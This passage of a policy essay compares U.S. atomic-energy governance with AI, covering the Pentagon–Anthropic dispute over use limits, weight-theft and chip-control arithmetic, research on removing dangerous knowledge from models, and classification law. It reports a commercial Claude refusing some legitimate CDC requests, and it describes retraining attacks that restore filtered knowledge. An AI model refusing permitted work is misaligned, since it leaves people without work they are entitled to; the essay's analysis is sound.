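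Companies could still decline the work. DuPont, which critics had called a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, accepted a fee of only one dollar above its costs at Hanford. It left in 1946, but General Electric took over the reactors and many of the workers, and plutonium production continued. DuPont later agreed to build and run the Savannah River plant for the Atomic Energy Commission. Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge until 1984.

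If Anthropic leaves, however, the Pentagon cannot hire another company to continue developing Claude, because Anthropic owns the weights and employs the people who know how to train the next version. The Pentagon can switch to a rival's model, but it would then depend on that rival. NSPM-11 is an attempt to get through contracts some of the control that the AEC had through ownership.

Plutonium of a given quality behaves the same whoever made it, but a model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses, depends on how its developer trained it. This difference helps the Pentagon's case, because a supplier's views can become part of the product. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice.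 But an army would have good reason to worry about a similar refusal during a battle.

### Should elected officials alone decide?

Trump and Hegseth argued that the President and the officials he appoints should decide how the armed forces fight, and that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public cannot vote out a company's chief executive. Contract limits can also be vague, and officers need to know before an operation whether a supplier will consider it "mass surveillance".

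The best evidence for the charge that Anthropic sought a veto over military decisions comes from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either limit. This would put a private company in the chain of command during an emergency. But the Pentagon could have avoided that by asking for fixed limits without exceptions, or by using another model for those tasks. Anthropic's limits applied to broad kinds of use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to control military decisions in any other way.

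The principle of civilian control, meaning elected leaders' authority over the armed forces, also does not settle whether an AI company can set limits on military use. Unlike a general who rejects a lawful order, a company that turns down a contract does not violate the principle, because it was never under the President's command.

The argument from democracy would be stronger if Congress had decided what "lawful" means here. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main limits on them are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The Pentagon's internal oversight has also been weak. Congress's auditors reported in October that its council on responsible AI had held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025, and that seven of the department's ten authorised responsible-AI posts were still empty in February 2026, as Bot Mutiny notes. If Congress wrote clear rules on autonomous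 weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have much less reason to insist on its own, at least for surveillance.

### May a supplier decline to sell?

Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government was free not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer what its product cannot safely do. This supports the limit on autonomous weapons more than the limit on surveillance.

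Anthropic did want to sell Claude, but with conditions, and other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon. To separate permitted from forbidden uses, officials would have had to examine each contractor's work. Katsas accepted that a "clean break" was a reasonable way to avoid this. The burden he described is real, but it is a better reason for removing Claude from military systems than for calling Anthropic a security risk.

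A refusal would also matter more if only one company had what the armed forces needed. In April 2026, while the government was defending its measures in court, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws. If a model had no rival, its developer's conditions could in effect become national policy. The government might then invoke the Defense Production Act, but no court has decided whether that law could force a developer to drop limits on use or retrain a model. For most military work in 2026, the Pentagon had many alternatives, so Anthropic's refusal made one product unavailable without preventing the armed forces from doing anything lawful.

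The government had so many alternatives that it had little need to punish the refusal, and the penalty may deter other suppliers. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). DuPont left Hanford in 1946 and still won government work later, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an AI company that wants to keep its limits cannot count on the same treatment.

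## Does AI have the features that allowed atomic energy to be divided?

Several features of atomic energy made it possible to divide. Inspectors could count fissile material, and a bomb looked nothing like a power station. When Congress acted in 1946, the government also owned nearly everything in the field, no other country had a bomb, and nobody was selling atomic power. AI has developed under almost the opposite conditions, although the chips used to train it resemble fissile material in some ways.

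### Counting plutonium, weights and chips

A government can keep accounts of plutonium because nobody can make more without a reactor, and removing some reduces the stock. In 2012 the Department of Energy published a balance for 1944 to 2009. The United States had made or acquired 111.7 tonnes and still had 95.4. The records and the measurements differed by about 2.4 tonnes, enough for about 300 bombs at the 8 kilograms per bomb that inspectors use. Much of the gap came from poor measurements in the early decades and from material stuck in pipes and waste. The accounts never balanced perfectly, but the government could use them to tell how large the discrepancy was.

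Nobody can keep such accounts for a model's weights. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, which is another word for weights, and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A 10-gigabit link, ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10¹⁰ bits a second, so copying the whole model takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. The developer still has the original, and a stocktake the next morning would find everything in place. The best defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At 10 megabits a second the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives the developer's staff a chance to notice. If they do not, they have no way to get the copy back or to find out how many more the thief has made.

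Computing power is a better candidate. Hatz reviews the arguments for controlling it. Supporters point out that advanced chips are physical objects and come from a few suppliers. They also accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium, because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel.

Another difficulty is that there is no fixed number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Meta says its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training took about 1.1 million chip-days. That is a little over two months with 16,000 chips, or about three years with 1,000. The same chips can then train another model. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing power needed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the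 amount required for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. An inspector who counted chips would therefore have to keep reassessing what a given number of chips could train, whereas the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium has been used for decades.

### Can a developer leave out the dangerous part?

Bombs and power stations share a fuel chain but are easy to tell apart. Even when a permitted weapon looked the same as a forbidden one, inspectors could measure a difference. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that were identical from the outside. A treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. No instrument can distinguish AI models in this way. Researchers can test a model's skill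 at hacking, but a poor result may only mean that they prompted it badly.

The nearest thing to a separate civilian form of AI would be a general model without the dangerous skills, but hacking is hard to leave out, as Anthropic's Mythos model shows. Anthropic's researchers asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos to do this. The skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

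Only Anthropic can confirm how it trained the model, and a company has reasons to advertise its product as powerful. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested Mythos separately and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Anthropic's explanation is also plausible, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

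Biology may be easier to separate, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in a small number of specialised texts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never read those texts would lack that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more terms taken from papers on dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the total. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about weapons-relevant biology asked in a form that made guessing difficult.

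The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of the filtered kind of text. After 10,000 steps, the models remained resistant to learning it. Earlier methods, meant to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

This was a good result for a safeguard on open-weight models, but it would not stop a government. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run the attack could cheaply extend it. They think collecting good text would be harder, since their harmless test material cost more than $200,000 to prepare. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when given the relevant passage, which a web search could provide.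 A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

Filtering therefore resembles the denatured plutonium of 1946, in that it delays an opponent by an amount that depends on the opponent's resources.

### More precise ways to remove knowledge

Discarding whole documents is wasteful, because it can remove an entire article on growing vegetables in water over one sentence about infections. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. A small program labelled the medical words in each document, and they replaced those words with a placeholder in the training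 data.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The filtered model scored near chance on medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a danger to avoid it.

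*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to an actual division. The researchers gave a model a large shared core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. When the training text was about virology, the training program always updated the virology module but updated the core only about half the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collected mainly in that module, which the researchers could switch off afterwards. With four modules to switch on or off, a developer could get 16 versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering the training data would require a separate run for each version.

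This would let a company sell a model to the public with the cybersecurity module off and to the Pentagon with it on. Anthropic supplied computing power for some of the experiments, so at least one leading developer is interested. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confined knowledge of biology to a set of weights that the researchers could erase. For the same amount of biology removed, this method did less damage than data filtering to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

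Another approach is to make the model actively worse at a subject during its original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed far more text to restore the medical knowledge than after filtering alone.

| Experiment | Weights in the models | Subject removed | Main result | Main limit |
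|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology relevant to weapons | Resisted 10,000 steps of retraining | Failed when the model could read the missing facts |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | 7,000-fold loss of training efficiency on medical text | Medicine only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, one programming language | Nearly matched filtering, in one training run | Retrained on only 500,000 tokens |
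| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, for the result given | Medicine | More than 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone | Medicine only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge |

All these models are tiny by current standards. The largest has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the trillion-parameter model in the copying example. Rathi and Radford found that removal works better as models grow, and so did Roland and colleagues. But a much more capable model may be better at inferring what its developer left out.

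The results are weak evidence about hacking. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, not whether it could break into a computer. A model that reads and writes code well might find flaws without having seen any security papers, and the researchers warn that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. Removing the skill after training looks even less promising. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that tests of such methods mostly check a model's outputs, while attackers keep finding the knowledge still in its weights.

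Developers of specialised biological models have already tried leaving some data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, excluded data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. Until recently nobody had tested how well this filtering resists tampering, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

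Filtering might also make models worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that, with enough computing power, models learned best from unfiltered text. But the paper studied filters that remove low-quality text. A narrow filter for dangerous biology probably harms a model much less, since O'Brien and colleagues found no general loss of performance.

A developer can therefore probably keep some biological knowledge out of a general model, at least against attackers with modest resources. But there is no good evidence yet that a developer can make a model excellent at programming and poor at hacking.

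### What the government versions change

Companies already sell separate versions of their models to the government, but these differ mostly in what they refuse and where they run, so they may not be the beginning of a division. Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material and understands intelligence and defence documents better, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it is also better at languages and dialects that matter to national security.

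On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 3 million military and civilian staff could use them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Pentagon had spent months testing the security of the military ChatGPT before approving it for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

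These military versions are for office work. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT as a tool for reading and writing long documents and planning logistics, and Grok as one for research and tracking supplies, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026). The Pentagon does not allow either to be used in combat or to select targets, and the companies do not train their models on its data.

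A "military" label on an AI product is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Pentagon's ChatGPT drafts memos, while Mythos, a general model, can break into computers. A government version changes who can use a model, on which network and under what rules. It would divide the technology itself only if the developer also removed some ability from the civilian version, as Roland and colleagues' modules might allow.

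### Whose money and whose scientists?

The government paid for the atomic bomb, whereas AI companies and their investors are paying for AI. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project founded in 1945, brought together more than 60 specialists to discuss the comparison. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, so the first figure is a generous adjustment for inflation.

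The Pentagon is a small customer next to such sums. In July 2025 it turned to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for help using AI for national security, in agreements worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Together the four agreements come to at most $800 million, or 0.2 per cent of $400 billion.

The companies also employ most of the people who know how to build frontier models. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, while most federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year. The AEC could recruit experts more easily because its laboratories already had the scientists and unique equipment, and anyone who wanted to work on bombs or large reactors could not do so elsewhere.

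A commission with the AEC's powers would therefore need the companies' staff as well as their property, and it would have to persuade the staff to stay. The government still has considerable power as a regulator, as the Commerce Department showed when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. But it can only allow, forbid or buy what companies decide to make, whereas the AEC itself decided what to make, within limits set by the President.

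### A lead measured in months

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until 1949. American AI companies have a shorter lead. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which reasons at length before it answers, about four months after OpenAI first showed a model of that kind.

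Any division that Congress imposed on American developers would cover only some of the available models. If those developers all removed virology knowledge from their public models, a user could still download a Chinese model that had it.

China's government also wants civilian and military development to support each other. President Xi Jinping made this policy, "military-civil fusion", a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became head of a new commission to oversee it. That year's national AI plan applied the policy to AI and called for technology to pass in both directions between civilian and military research. It is less clear how well this works. State-owned arms makers have long dominated military contracts, and Chinese companies that sell abroad have good reason to avoid military links that could bring American sanctions.

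The United States divided atomic energy while competing with a rival that did not. From 1953 a single Soviet ministry, under the cover name Medium Machine Building, ran both the bomb programme and the country's first nuclear power station. The United States let private companies own reactors in 1954, five years after losing its monopoly on the bomb, partly to compete with the Soviet Union. Its early lead had made it easier for Congress to insist on secrecy and government ownership, but the country separated weapons from power stations after losing that lead. American officials who oppose dividing AI can argue with some force that a rival without such a division will adopt new models faster, but the atomic record weakens that argument.

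### An industry that already exists

Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942. The first full-scale American power station opened 15 years later. In 1963, a utility ordered a large reactor for Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the first ordered because the buyer expected it to be cheaper than coal. Before then, the main civilian products were radioactive isotopes for medicine and research. Oak Ridge sent the first shipment to a cancer hospital in St Louis on 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act.

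Congress could therefore write the rules before there was an industry to resist them. No company yet had a plant or customers to lose to the government's monopoly.

AI reached the public before it reached the military. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 more than 800 million people were using it every week. The Pentagon got its own version almost four years after the public did. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. They ended for several reasons, but an agency that restricts a widely used model will always hear from the people who depend on it.

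A large market makes a government monopoly much harder to introduce, and it means that any rule for separating civilian from military AI has to fit products people already use. Regulation is still possible, since governments license medicines and aircraft that millions of people use.

### The argument over the analogy

Critics of the nuclear analogy have pointed to many of these differences. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2023 article in which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison emphasised three: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories, and it changes too quickly for slow negotiations. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion added that people understand what a nuclear explosion does, whereas the risks of AI are uncertain and spread across civilian life. The Federation concluded that the analogy was "informative and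 incomplete".

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more worried about the analogy's effect on policy. She notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that the Energy Secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She also cites two critics in *Foreign Affairs* who argue that a powerful AI model can be released publicly for anyone to use and improve, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent.

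But Gibbons finds one part of the comparison useful. A president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She argues that in both cases one person has too much responsibility. This was truer of AI companies before June 2026, when the government began to intervene in the release of new models.

Defenders of the analogy mostly accept the differences between atomic energy and AI. Hatz argues that the 43 works in her review use nuclear history in ways that do not require a close match. They draw on it for a vocabulary to describe competition between states, for warnings about past mistakes, and for evidence that governments once seriously considered very ambitious plans. She writes that learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a reasonable defence of studying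 the history, but it does not support any particular policy, because the analogy could be useful in all these ways even if a commission or a treaty would not work for AI.

Fujimoto and Benz make the stronger claim that nuclear arms control is a satisfactory template for military AI. They argue that the stakes are comparable, that AI researchers already know the basic ideas, and that no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could verify. The last reason is the best one, but it also shows the main weakness in their case, because those agreements relied on physical measurements and Fujimoto and Benz concede that AI has no equivalent.

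Most of this debate is about weapons and treaties. The fact that AI is digital matters less for control within one country. Congress divided space and cryptography between civilian and military agencies by the purpose of the work, without any material to count. But Congress did not have to take over a large private industry to make those divisions, whereas giving a commission the Atomic Energy Commission's powers over AI would require it to.

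### What large chip clusters restore

The analogy works best for the data centers where companies train their models. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis that needed roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small city. Such a site is hard to hide, slow to move, and dependent on chips that very few companies can make. In these respects it resembles an enrichment plant. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than it was for past nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

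Control over clusters also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. Holding the trillion-parameter model takes a terabyte of memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes, provide slightly more than that and fit in a single server, so the thief could run the model for a few users. Serving millions of people, or running many thousands of copies at once to search for software flaws, would still take a very large number of chips. Controlling clusters would therefore restrict large-scale use, but it would not stop a small group that needs only one copy.

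An inspector could not tell from the chips what they are used for. At an enrichment plant, an inspector can take a sample of uranium and measure whether it is enriched to 4 per cent or 90. In a data centre, the same chips can train a model for banks and then one for choosing military targets, and the inspector would have to examine the software and the data to tell the difference.

American export controls already avoid the need to separate civilian from military users of AI chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to send the most advanced chips to China, with limits set mainly by a chip's performance. The rules cover civilian companies as well as the army, because officials in Washington have little means of knowing who is using a chip once it has arrived.

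## Could AI research and models be classified as atomic data were?

Licences for AI chips restrict hardware, but anyone can read a published paper on how to train a model. Congress saw a similar gap in 1946, since government ownership of the atomic plants would do little good if other countries could read how to build their own. The Atomic Energy Act therefore made most knowledge of atomic energy secret, including knowledge the government had not helped produce.

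### From spreading information to controlling it

Physicists began atomic secrecy themselves. In February 1939 Leo Szilard started asking colleagues to withhold papers on fission, because he feared that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. By June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing papers before publication. It sent sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them later under their original dates, so that their authors would keep the credit.

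Quist suggests in *Security Classification of Information* that withholding one paper made a real difference. The paper showed that graphite was very good at slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

After the war, Senator McMahon's first draft of the Act left "basic scientific information" unrestricted and let the commission restrict only "related technical information", separating results from the techniques for achieving them. One witness told McMahon's committee that in his experience the two overlapped and would be very hard to separate.

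The committee gave up the distinction in April 1946, when it turned a section about spreading information into one about controlling it. It did so partly because of the spy scandal in Canada. According to a study by the government historian Richard Hewlett, published by the House Committee on Government Operations, Secretary of War Robert Patterson had also pointed out that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop private citizens from passing on military information they had discovered themselves.

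The committee responded with Restricted Data, a category that kept atomic information secret until the commission released it. The U.S. Congress defined the category to cover "all data" on atomic weapons, fissile material and atomic power.

Other information is classified only when an official decides that it needs protection. Restricted Data requires no such decision, so lawyers call it "born classified". The word "all" in its definition extends the category to private work. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised the AEC that Congress seemed to have intended this, but he admitted that the reading was "not lacking in difficulties" and suggested a clarifying amendment, which Congress never passed.

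The category even includes foreign discoveries. Under the version of the law in the US Code (2010), the energy authorities and the head of the CIA can jointly remove information about other nations' atomic programmes from the category, which implies that the information was in it to begin with.

The Act prohibited passing on Restricted Data but not discovering it. Anyone who passed it on with reason to believe that this would harm the United States or help another country could get ten years in prison. Anyone who intended either result could get twenty years or, in the worst cases, life imprisonment or death. Contractors also had to keep the data from any employee whom the FBI had not investigated.

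### Letting industry in

The AEC inherited hundreds of thousands of secret wartime documents. Releasing them was slow because someone had to review each one first. In August 1948 the AEC opened most basic research in physics and biology, but not research on fission or the heaviest elements, so nobody could work openly on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the category almost unchanged but made it easier to release information. The AEC could previously publish only what would not harm the country's defence. The new test was whether publication involved "undue risk", which let officials accept some danger in return for a benefit. They also had to keep reviewing what was still secret. Officials normally declassify a fact rather than a document, and the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* notes that one such decision can allow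 many documents to be declassified.

From April 1955, companies could apply for permits to read secret data useful in their business, provided they followed the AEC's security rules. This suited reactor builders, whose technology had limited military value.

In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which might let a country enrich uranium cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. The AEC did not want to ban the work, because European companies were already doing it. In 1961 it extended its permit rules to centrifuge companies, including those that did not want government data. Its own contractors then advanced far beyond private industry. Later in the decade the AEC asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and all four complied.

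The AEC adopted a milder rule for newer methods of separating isotopes. Researchers could work openly until a method showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of bomb material, and then had to report it. Quist remarks that such information becomes secret at "adolescence" instead of at birth.

### The Progressive

Publishers usually complied with the AEC's requests. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

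In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret" by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training and no security clearance. Morland had worked out the principles of the bomb by reading public sources, touring weapons plants with official permission and interviewing staff. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy powers, sued to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

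The magazine argued that the article only assembled public facts, and that Congress had gone too far by making a whole subject secret. Government lawyers replied that even Morland's original work could be Restricted Data. They said that facts that were harmless separately could become dangerous when someone put them together correctly.

Courts nearly always reject a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden of proof. Warren applied a test from that case for whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He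 also held that the law was neither vague nor too broad, but he did not specifically address whether Congress could make a private citizen's ideas secret at birth.

No higher court ever ruled on the case. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about bombs as a hobby, had set out his own conclusions in a letter to a senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government then dropped its case as pointless while the appeal was pending, and Morland's article came out in November.

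Energy Department officials told Congress that the law had been effective, since a court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey answered that it had not suppressed the information, and he was clearly right. The lawsuit even made the article more useful, because the government released a statement in which the Secretary of Defense confirmed that Morland had the basic principles right. When McCloskey suggested that the threat of the law was now a stronger weapon than the law itself, a department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true".

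### SILEX

The department has had more success with owners willing to cooperate. In 1992 an Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. In June 2001 the Federal Register (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified certain elements of the process as Restricted Data, although private companies had generated the information.

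Under a 1998 regulation, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can make such a decision, personally and in writing. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the department had introduced this rule after public interest groups criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data. This decision was the first made under the new procedure, but officials had treated private work as secret before. In a later correction, Secrecy News cited officials who recalled at least two other cases, one involving a company's research on laser fusion in the early 1970s.

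The owners of SILEX did not contest the decision. They had little reason to, since a company that hopes to sell enrichment services already wants to keep its process from competitors. The case shows that the government can classify private technology when the owner also wants secrecy, but it is not evidence that the law would survive a challenge from an owner who wanted to publish.

### What the government could classify in AI

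AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so the ordinary classification rules apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains that the government normally has to own or control information before it can classify it. Under President Carter's 1978 order, if private researchers had not used classified information, officials could not classify the product of their research until the government acquired a property interest in it. President Obama's 2009 order kept the basic limit.

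Published research is the least suitable for classification because copies of a paper are on computers around the world within hours. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told Congress in 1980 that public material could not be "later rebottled as a secret". To keep research secret, officials would have to read papers before publication and forbid some of them, which no existing law allows for private AI research. They could ask researchers to submit papers voluntarily, as the NSA did with cryptographers, but researchers could refuse.

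A law that made AI research secret from birth would also produce absurd results. If it followed the atomic model and included foreign work, an American engineer could commit a crime by explaining a Chinese paper that anyone in China could read.

Unpublished methods are easier to protect because companies already guard them as trade secrets. The government can classify a method that a contractor develops for it, or one that draws on classified information. A patent office secrecy order would rarely help, because a company that wants to keep a training method secret has no reason to apply for a patent. To restrict any other method, the government would need a new law from Congress or the company's agreement.

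Congress would also have to define which methods to classify. McMahon's committee could not separate science from technique in 1946, and doing so for AI would be harder because companies use much the same training methods for chatbots, translation and drug research. The AEC's rule for new enrichment methods offers a better model than secrecy from birth. Researchers could work openly until a method passed some test of danger. However, the AEC could ask whether a process would produce enough uranium for a bomb, and there is no comparable threshold for a more efficient way of training models. The method may already be in several published papers by the time a developer uses it to train a dangerous model.

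Model weights are the most natural thing to classify because they form a single file, few people need to handle it, and anyone who steals it has the finished model. Under present rules, the government could classify the weights of a model that it trained itself or that a contractor trained on secret documents. It could not classify a commercial model's weights without buying the model or getting a new law.

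Classifying a model's weights would burden its developer. Everyone with access to the weights would need a security clearance, which the many foreign citizens at leading AI companies generally cannot get. The company could perhaps keep selling access to the model, since customers see its answers and not its weights. But customers can use those answers to train a similar model, a technique called distillation, so officials would have to decide how many answers would reveal the secret. This question does not arise for open-weight models, because the public already has the weights.

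Test results are the simplest case. The government can classify the results of its own tests, and the classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409 relies on this power. It cannot normally classify a company's own results unless the company used secret test questions or methods. If results for a model on public sale are classified, company staff without clearances may learn that officials consider the model dangerous but not why, so they cannot fix the weakness.

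The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to one small part of AI. Morland gathered scattered public facts and inferred what was missing, and a language model trained on the internet can do something similar. If a model accurately described a secret part of a bomb, the text would arguably be Restricted Data, because the definition applies however the data was produced. Under the government's 1979 argument, this would be true even if every source was public. No court has considered whether the weights that produced the text would be secret too.

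### Algorithms, weights and the First Amendment

Any new secrecy law would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest analysis of how courts might treat AI. Mark and Scher identify legal obstacles to licensing and research classification, although they regard both as sound policies.

They argue that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the weights. They rely mainly on a case from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, complained that the rule stopped him from teaching or publishing it. A federal court agreed that his source code, the version that programmers write and read, was a form of speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend this to object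 code, the translated version that only machines use.

Training algorithms resemble Bernstein's source code because engineers write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher compare the weights to object code because both are instructions for a machine and nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one. They acknowledge that the *Bernstein* decision does not bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

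Critics can object that in a language model, function and expression are inseparable. The weights exist to produce language, unlike the object code of an encryption program. Mark and Scher themselves think that the First Amendment probably protects text that people write with a model's help. If so, a ban on sharing the weights would restrict a tool for speaking, and courts have been suspicious of such restrictions. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither is speech.

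This objection is serious, but it probably does not make weights immune from regulation. Courts have often upheld limits on software when the government was concerned with what the software did rather than the ideas it contained. A rule against releasing models that can break into hospital computer systems would fit that pattern, but a rule against releasing models that criticise the government would not. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, which developers publish partly so that other researchers can study them, than for models that developers do not intend to publish.

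Classifying research would be harder to defend than restricting model weights, because it would stop people from publishing their own ideas. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint and apply the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Writing in September 2025, they noted that AI had not yet caused any destruction that the government could cite, whereas everyone knew how destructive a hydrogen bomb could be.

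Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of serious software flaws, which gives the government better evidence of possible harm. But to turn a paper on training methods into an attack, someone would have to obtain the chips, train a model, and use it before defenders had repaired their systems, so the harm is hard to call direct or immediate. In 1979, though, the government claimed only that Morland's article might help other countries get the hydrogen bomb sooner, and Judge Warren accepted that. A frightened judge might accept a similarly indirect harm from AI.

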